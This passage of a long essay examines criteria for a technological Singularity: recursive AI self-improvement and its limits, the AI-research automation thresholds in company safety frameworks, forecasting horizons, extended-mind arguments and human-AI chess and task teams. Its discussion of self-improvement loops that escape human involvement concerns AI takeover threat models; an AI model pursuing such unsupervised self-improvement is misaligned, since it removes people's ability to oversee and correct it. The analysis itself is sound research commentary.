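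These are good explanations of why Engelbart's team did not pull far ahead of everyone else, but the second applies to AI companies too. A company that writes its own software but buys its chips and electricity cannot speed up their production by improving the software. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could improve a great deal through better code and more servers before it needed new factories. That may be true, but Engelbart's machines never did the thinking, so his case cannot show it and is stronger evidence about augmentation than about AI.

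### Whether the gains become too hard to find

Hanson objected more generally in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls. Computer aids had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had also become harder.

Thorstad gives figures for this pattern. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He expects AI research to become less productive too, whether people or machines do it, because he attributes the decline to the problems being studied.

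But Moore's law held throughout those years because companies made up for the eighteenfold decline in research productivity by spending far more and hiring far more people. If AI could do the research, companies could run more copies of it, and each improvement would make every copy more productive. Thorstad's argument is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how quickly the amount of research would grow.

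The disagreement is easier to see in a formula of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. In a self-improvement loop both may rise, and whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on which rises faster.

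Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes a year, and every doubling doubles the effort the AI can put into research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much effort as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and the tenth doubling takes 38 years. The AI improves itself without people in both cases, but most people would call only the first an explosion.

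Thorstad's objection is strongest against claims that the growth would be both very fast and very long. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which the AI's intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, and approaches infinity at month 18. He says such claims need extraordinary evidence, and finds that Chalmers offered very little. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one moment in the early history of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small.

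But he concedes that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. So his argument is mainly about how far a self-improvement loop could go, and much less about whether one could start.

Yudkowsky would say that the history of human research is a poor guide. People have reinvested their discoveries in farms, schools and laboratories, but they could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself. This is a fair reason to discount the history, but it leaves both sides with little evidence about how large the returns from such changes would be.

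Recent estimates fall between progress that soon slows and growth without limit. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a probability of about 60% that, once AI had fully automated AI research, better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. It gives a probability of about 20% that more than ten years of progress would be compressed into the same time. These are guesses based on a model with very uncertain inputs.

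*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economics-based models suggested. This result is compatible with ten years of progress in one year, which would be dramatic but finite.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies need a threshold because they have promised stronger safeguards once their models can do enough AI research. They revise their safety frameworks often, but the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each set two levels.

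| Company | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | AI can cause about two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, or roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective training compute |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
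| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress from its historical rate | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost |

Effective training compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that this measure had been growing about 35-fold a year, which would be about 1,200-fold over two years.

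Several of these levels measure speed. Anthropic's second level is a doubling of the pace of progress, which would require only half of the research work to become instant while people did the other half as before. OpenAI presents its second level as full automation, but a fivefold speed-up would require only 80% of the work to become instant. A company could therefore reach either figure with people still doing essential work. Google DeepMind's second level comes closest to the third criterion because it requires AI to replace whole teams, but it does not require each generation to lead to another improvement of the same size, so it could be met with a *k* below 1.

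The differences are reasonable because the companies want a warning before AI research becomes dangerous. A threshold they could confirm only after a self-improvement loop was running would be of little use as a warning.

### Which parts of research are easiest to automate

AI can improve itself without people only if it can do every part of AI research, and some parts are easier to automate than others. For example, if a laboratory wanted a small model to deceive its users less often and had a reliable way to measure deception, an AI agent could try a method, check the score and try again as often as the budget allowed.

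Work of this kind is an important part of AI research, and probably the part that suits machines best. But someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving and how to measure them. Making a small model more honest also would not show that an agent could design a more capable successor to itself.

Judging an untested idea is harder, because there is no score to check. Poor judgement would hold back the loop more if each experiment took longer. Suppose one idea in ten works and an AI picks ideas at random. If each test takes an hour, the AI will need about ten hours on average to find one that works.

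If each test requires training a large model for three months, the same search will take about two and a half years, unless the laboratory can run several tests at once. Someone who can tell in advance which ideas are worth testing would make the search much faster. If only people can do that, the technology still needs them to improve.

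## The fourth criterion: a future that cannot be predicted

The fourth criterion classifies a technology as Singularity-level if its arrival ends useful forecasting. It concerns what people can foresee, whereas the first three concern a machine or an economy, which someone could in principle examine. People can still plan after augmentation. A better spreadsheet, for example, may surprise everyone, but the company that buys it can still write next year's budget.

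Vinge used the idea in his fiction in the 1980s. In one set of stories, a few people cut off from the world in devices called "bobbles" come out to find everyone else gone. They work out that innovations had begun to take months instead of years, and then days, before the record stopped. The Long Now Foundation quotes their description of this event, the Singularity, as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and those models are "beyond our intelligence".

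### Why a greater mind would be hard to foresee

In his 1993 paper, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to run into this problem. When they tried to work out in detail what technology might do, they met "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond that wall, and now even interplanetary ones did. This is weak evidence that the future can't be predicted, because novels, unlike forecasts, need characters that readers can follow.

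The better argument is that we cannot predict a mind greater than our own. Anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman chess program could play those moves and be just as strong, so weaker players cannot predict them. But they can still predict that the program will win, because they only need to know that it is trying to win and is very good at chess. The argument therefore shows that we would be bad at predicting a greater mind's methods. To show that we could not predict the results either, Vinge would also have to show that we could not know its aims.

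The threshold depends on what "useful" means. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson in 1998, pointed out that a prediction need not be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good reasons to think it very likely. By Nielsen's standard, the future is unpredictable only when we have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Perhaps no technology could bring that about. Anyone who wants a lower threshold has to specify whose plans must fail, because a pension fund that plans forty years ahead could lose the ability to make useful forecasts long before a bakery that plans for the next morning.

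### The objections of 1998

Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds, but Hanson's commenters more often attacked Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom noted that this is a strong claim, because it means that we know little about the world after the Singularity and that nobody could know more. In that case there would be no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell where any present action would lead. This is a good reason to hope the claim is false, but it is not evidence against it. The claim is also in tension with other things Vinge wrote. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, but choosing between nudges only makes sense if some of them make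 a good result more likely.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that its makers would decide its values, and that it would then use its power to make the world fit them. Forecasters could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out one possible future from each. Like the chess argument, this approach predicts the outcome from aims and ability together. It fails if the makers give the machine values they did not intend, which Bostrom acknowledged could happen. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we might be unable to work out what such a universe would look like.

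Hanson rejected the image of a wall and thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail mainly because they cannot think abstractly. People can, so someone could explain an unfamiliar kind of mind to us, and a group can understand things too complicated for any one member. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared the gap between us and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a new one, which has more memory and speed but is still the same sort of machine.

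Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had begun to find a similar view more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition. However, being able to understand something eventually doesn't mean we can predict it. If a machine reached a decision in a day and we needed thirty years to follow its reasoning, Hanson would be right that our minds could understand it, but we would still not have predicted the decision.

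Nielsen argued that physics and mathematics limit every mind, however clever. Relativity very probably rules out signals that travel faster than light. In 1982, physicists needed only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that the problem Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Nielsen hoped that complexity theory would supply more such limits, and the recent proofs that VP ≠ VNP do so, although AI wrote them.

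Vinge accepted these examples as exceptions to his earlier suggestion that superhumans could reach any goal that people can state and objectively measure. But knowing these limits answers very little of what most people want to know. A chess player who knows that bishops stay on their own colour cannot tell how a game will go. Nielsen called his limits "arguably not so interesting", and was not sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

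Finney compared people facing superhuman minds to insects living among humans. A butterfly understands nothing, but it behaves as if it had a simple model of the world in which a person is a large animal to avoid. Some people do catch butterflies, so the model works. Lice and cockroaches even thrive alongside us. Finney thought that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without being able to follow their thoughts.

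Evolution fitted the butterfly's model to dangers its ancestors had survived, which did not include building sites. The Xerces blue was presumably as good at fleeing people as other butterflies were, but it died out in the early 1940s as San Francisco spread over the dunes where it lived. People would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time, so they would have even less basis for predicting what would happen.

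### Less understandable, but still predictable

In reply to these objections, Vinge made the milder claim that progress would be qualitatively different and "less knowable" than in the past, though he still leaned towards the strong version. The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer separates the singularity from earlier progress. Quantum mechanics, for example, was harder to understand than the physics before it, but people in 1930 could still plan their lives.

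Vinge's other wording, "less understandable", also replaces prediction with understanding, and it is possible to have one without the other. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

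No readable version of the proof exists yet. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why. Although the proof is very hard to understand, it has made something more predictable, because mathematicians can now estimate the number of primes below a given size with more confidence.

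There is also an example that supports Hanson's side. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement. Alpöge also expects his own proof to become much simpler, probably very soon, according to a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

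### The Concept Horizon

Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity". A horizon implies an observer, and it moves as the observer moves. He argued that most people have never had a working model of how technology and society develop, so for them the future became unpredictable long ago. More and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as before. But he thought large research organisations might learn to predict the whole system better than anyone had in the past.

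If Chislenko is right, unpredictability depends on who is making the prediction as well as on the technology. The statistician who ran the trial of a new vaccine may be able to predict its effects fairly reliably, while a patient may not. Two people could therefore classify the same machine differently and both be correct.

Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He thought the change might be too large for the person to remain the same, like the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child.

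A fixed observer would solve part of the problem, as a fixed human baseline did for the first criterion. The obvious choice is today's best forecasters, working without AI. If they could use AI, they might predict further ahead as it improved, so the horizon might keep receding. But so far AI has not been reliable at forecasting its own progress. Mowshowitz shows an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and dismissed anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated".

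### Forecasting error as a measure

One could then measure the criterion by asking the same forecasters every year about events three years away. The range has to stay fixed because almost everyone does worse at ten years than at one. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the best forecasters' average rose to 0.25 and stayed there, they would be doing no better than if they had answered 50% to every question.

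A 2022 tournament provides a small part of such a record. Its 169 participants were experts on particular threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions about world events had been very accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the progress that AI made.

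| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

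If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

But large forecasting errors do not always mean that a technology has transformed anything. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. These errors do not make carbon capture a Singularity-level technology, because it fell short of the forecasts.

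Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which predicted either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules worked well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The world was fairly predictable, even though expertise added little. A fair test would therefore have to include simple rules among the forecasters, and useful forecasting would end only when those rules failed too.

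### Surprises about AI and surprises about the world

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes regular forecasts about AI. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on questions including whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the median probabilities for 2030 as 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

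OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. As late as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a Riemann proof in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not update their forecasts, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

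The panel's question is still open, however, because its rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which the institute will not do until at least two years after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who noticed this rule, gave that date a probability of 2%. He will get an excellent score even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026, because a forecasting record partly measures how people worded the questions.

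The panel was also too cautious in a shorter-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from that spring on the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures these tasks by how long they take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

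In most of these errors about AI, progress arrived sooner than forecasters expected, so forecasters can correct for the bias by moving their dates earlier. The errors also concern when AI would reach particular milestones, not what would happen to the rest of the world afterwards. Reaching a milestone such as a proof about prime numbers does not by itself make next year's harvest or rents harder to predict.

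That could change if the same methods spread to other work. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's warning that they should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". If so, a self-improvement loop would come first and make the future unpredictable.

Forecasters still think they can distinguish between possible futures. In the spring survey, the panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity; 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture; and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge used. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. These forecasts resemble Hanson's fog more than a wall, because the possibilities are very different but the panel does not consider them equally likely.

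The panel could be wrong, and forecasters' past accuracy may not help us decide whom to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with their views about the risks facing humanity by 2100.

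## The view that no line separates an aid from a superhuman mind

Most of the people who proposed these criteria thought the Singularity was still to come. But at an AI conference in 1982, Vinge heard an audience member say that one version of it had happened centuries ago. In that version, people and their machines gradually grow into a single large organism, and Vinge later agreed that the change would probably be "gentle". If it was gentle enough, nobody would have noticed it. Writing, companies and computers would then be stages in one long process, with no point at which an aid to human minds became a superhuman mind.

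### Companies that know more than their staff

Damien Sullivan made the fullest case for this view on the Extropians' list in September 1998. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies make both, so he argued that they are already superintelligences. The chief executive is only human, but makes decisions that rest on far more thinking than one person could do.

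Sullivan credited language, writing, money and law with letting people cooperate on projects too large for any one of them to grasp. In the 1940s, firms and workers combined into a huge war machine, most of which broke up into civilian firms after the war. He thought linking brains directly would change what it means to be a person, but he expected a group of linked brains to work much like a good company, with lower training costs and perhaps more honesty.

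Anyone who judges minds by what they can do will find this view hard to reject. Sullivan agreed that a company has no superhuman consciousness, but definitions of superintelligence rarely require a machine to be conscious either, so pointing this out does not refute the view.

A better reply is that companies are superhuman only at work that divides into parts. One engineer can design a wing while another designs the brakes, but nobody can split the choice of a chess move that way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a hard internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves and had several strong young players to advise them.

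Even so, no individual could do a company's work on an airliner, and people have run their own affairs alongside companies for centuries. Sullivan's argument therefore counts against the view that any kind of superhuman ability is enough to end the human era. Vinge (2005) called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom" but still placed the Singularity in the future.

### People who think with their tools

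Chislenko reached a similar view by looking at individuals. In the 1990s he wrote about functional cyborgs, people whose machines stay outside their bodies but do what implants do for science fiction cyborgs. Nearly everyone alive counts as one by his self-test, which asked readers questions such as whether their bank deposits mattered more to them than their fat deposits and whether they could survive without technology.

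The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave an argument for this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Under their parity principle, if a process outside the head helps someone with a task, and we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head, we should call it thinking.

Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They do not claim this for every written fact, but Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, and trusts the entries because he accepted each one when he wrote it down.

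A phone meets these conditions for the numbers and appointments its owner has stored in it. It meets them less well for a web page the owner has never read and might not believe.

An AI assistant is a harder case. Suppose it reads a contract and finds a clause that could ruin the person signing it. We would call that thinking if it happened in someone's head, so the parity principle applies to it more clearly than to Otto's notebook. But the principle does not settle whose thinking it is. A lawyer who read the contract would also be thinking, and few clients regard their lawyer as part of their own mind. Clark and Chalmers considered such cases, and suggested that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a connection to a mind does not make something part of it, just as a mathematician's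 pencil does not do mathematics.

Clark defended the idea again in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), arguing that human brains are unusually good at making outside tools part of how they think, and in 2025 he extended the argument to generative AI. Even if he is right, tools do not necessarily make people superhuman. If people have always thought with tools, a superhuman mind must exceed what people can do with their tools. Vinge's researcher with a workstation would then be an ordinary human of 1993. On this reading, the extended mind raises the threshold for a superhuman mind but does not remove it.

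Michael Lorrey, another subscriber to the Extropians' list, thought the Singularity would always be in the future, because every generation would consider itself human, however far it had advanced. That works only if people advance as fast as their machines. A machine that improved faster would eventually surpass them, even if they still considered themselves human.

### How close the join has to be

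Vinge agreed with much of this but still thought there was a line. In his account of intelligence amplification, people improve interfaces for ordinary commercial reasons, and the result becomes a Singularity once the user and the computer are so closely joined that the user counts as superhuman. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, set this beside four other possibilities, which are listed in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. Three are the other routes from his 1993 paper, through AI, biology and networks. In the network version, which he now called the Internet scenario, people and the machines that connect them work together so well that the whole can "be considered a superhuman being". The fourth, Digital Gaia, was new. In it, the network of tiny processors built into everyday objects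 becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

Sullivan could say that the Internet scenario came true before the Internet existed. Vinge's wording doesn't specify who has to consider the network a superhuman being, or on what grounds.

Vinge came back to the problem in *The Technological Singularity*, a 2010 talk in which he asked, "How intimate can the user interface become?" He paraphrased the novelist David Brin's answer that computers might form an extra layer of the brain and supply as much processing power as anyone wanted, while the living part supplied "desire, setting goals and aims". Vinge noted that many enthusiasts found this path comforting, because people who kept getting smarter might follow the Singularity as easily as past technological revolutions. He was less sure, at least if the change happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

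Vinge's 1993 paper suggests measuring how close the join is by its bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine each second. He thought a link of 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. He also wondered whether future minds would distinguish themselves from others by the bandwidth of the connection. But anyone with normal sight already receives at least a million bits a second through the eyes without becoming superhuman. The bottleneck is probably the person, since Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. A faster link might mostly deliver information they had no time to use.

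Dependence is easier to observe, since one can take the machine away and see what its user can no longer do. But it is a poor guide to ability. Someone may depend completely on a pacemaker without thinking any better, and a driver who gets lost without satellite navigation may have a worse sense of direction than before using it.

The remaining possibility is to ask who decides. In Brin's picture, people have handed over much of the thinking but still choose the aims. That could leave them like the owner of a racehorse, who chooses the race but does not make the horse any faster. The owner's choice matters a great deal, but to judge whether joining a person to a machine has produced a better mind, we need to know whether the pair does better than the machine would alone.

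Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write this as a formula. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the AI alone, and P(H+A) that of the two together. Then

Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

If a person scores 50, a machine scores 80 and the pair scores 70, augmentation is 20 and synergy is −10. The machine helped the person a lot, but it would have scored higher alone.

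### Chess teams since 1998

Chess is a good test because Vinge proposed it himself and the results are easy to measure. In 1993 he noted that programs could already beat almost all humans. He wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to see whether a person could use the programs' power "to get something even better".

Kasparov had the same hope. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, described the aim as the highest level of chess ever played. He tried playing with a computer's help in June 1998, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, both men could consult a chess program and a database of a million games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. This time they tied 3–3, and Kasparov won only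 in a playoff too fast for either player to use a laptop. The programs had apparently removed most of his advantage. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called the match an "utterly futile exercise".

The teams soon did better in freestyle tournaments, which players could enter with any mixture of people and machines. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs had a better process for directing their machines. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reports that human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008, so they had synergy as well as augmentation. For a few years, then, intelligence amplification produced the strongest player in the world, though only at chess.

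Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls a 2017 game he won against the Russian champion, in which he played a move that both people and programs had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He thinks such discoveries became much harder once programs began to use neural networks, and that the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error, whereas the winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses.

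The 33rd final ended in August 2025. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title. Six others missed it because they had drawn all their games, including the one against Dronov. In the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

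The players may still add something despite these draws. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a good human idea may not be enough to beat an opponent with a strong engine. But the results no longer indicate which players have such ideas. A person without an engine has almost no chance against one. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts the engines at about 3,600 on the Elo scale, where the best humans are below 2,900. He told a reader that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

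Shoresh found that human judgement might still be useful in principle. He paired a strong engine with a weaker program trained to imitate human moves, and found that the two together had a high potential to do better than either alone, provided that something could identify which to trust in each position. He then trained a network to make that choice, and it chose better than a chess expert did. This suggests that a machine could also take over the job of directing the machines, which the amateurs had done so well in 2005.

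People can also learn from an engine and then play without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better on their own. This is augmentation, since the grandmasters do all the thinking during the game.

### Experiments outside chess

In most other work the gap between people and machines is smaller, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well the two work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and calculate while the researchers checked samples of the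 work.

Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If *g* is 0.53, for instance, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

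AI usually helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. The results varied widely in the 2024 analysis, where synergy was 0.46 when the human was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do not. In over 95% of the systems they examined, the person had the final say.

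Doctors can also gain little from using an AI that outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These experiments may underestimate what people can add, because most of them gave participants no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants in only ten were told the correct answers as they went along. Synergy was about 0.3 when participants got both the correct answers and explanations of the AI's advice, and −0.31 when they got only the explanations. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with zero, and no study had varied the feedback to test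 its effect. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a job, which fits what we know about companies.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, are more optimistic. They analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. They gained about 24 percentage points when they could talk with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, and 16 points with a small Llama model that scored only 39% alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying. Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at the questions, and was higher in people who were better at working out what information the AI had.

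*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), by contrast, places GPT-4o among the systems that do better without a human partner. Both models date from 2024, and people would probably have less room to help a current one. The paper also derives that an ideal team, which weighs all its evidence correctly, is always at least as accurate as either member, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the human knows.

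This gives "so close" a clearer meaning than bandwidth or dependence does. A person remains a working part of the combined mind as long as they have relevant knowledge that the machine lacks and they can tell when it matters. The last such knowledge may be of what they themselves want. The experiments can hardly measure what that knowledge contributes, because most use questions the researchers can already answer.

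### Small steps and large differences

The view that there is no line appeals mostly because each step is small. A notebook is only a little more helpful than a good memory, a phone only a little more than a notebook, and so on up to machines that do not exist yet. If no step turns an aid into a superhuman mind, it seems the last machine in the series must be an aid too.

The view that no line separates an aid from a superhuman mind repeats a very old mistake, which philosophers know from the puzzle of the heap of sand. A heap remains a heap when someone removes one grain, and so apparently remains a heap when only one grain is left. But small differences add up. A mind that became 1% more capable a thousand times over would end up about 21,000 times as capable as it began, even if nobody noticed any single improvement.

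A gradual process can cross a real threshold. Fermi's pile did so when his workers added one more layer, much like the ones before. If the self-improvement loop has a similar threshold, engineers could reach it through ordinary product releases.

Sullivan's own account of progress contains a different kind of boundary, the point at which a person is no longer needed. He described an unaided brain as doing three jobs: thinking of possibilities, evaluating them and remembering them. Paper took over much of the remembering and computers much of the evaluating, which left the brain free to come up with ideas. "The next step is obvious", he wrote, though he saw no reason why it should make growth explosive. The earlier steps changed how people worked, but once a machine comes up with the ideas as well, the person has no job left in the process.

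Sullivan and Chislenko are right that people have long done things no unaided mind could do, and probably right that nobody will be able to say when intelligence amplification turns into something else. Neither point shows that the change makes no difference. In correspondence chess, nobody can name the game in which players stopped adding much to their engines, but it probably came after 2017, when Edwards could still beat a champion with a move the programs had missed, and before 2025, when the only wins in a world final resulted from a player's death.

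## Whether jumps in technology make jumps in the world

Two of the criteria, a superhuman mind and a self-improvement loop, concern machines, while the other two, the speed of change and the prediction horizon, concern the world around them. Someone can therefore expect machine intelligence to leap suddenly but human affairs to change gradually. Machines could also improve smoothly while the world changes abruptly. Even a single measure can look abrupt or gradual depending on the scale of the graph, as with Kurzweil's "knee of the curve".

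### More's Surge

Max More wrote in 1998 that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous", and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to do anything large, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. He cited office computers as a precedent. Businesses had used them for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work.

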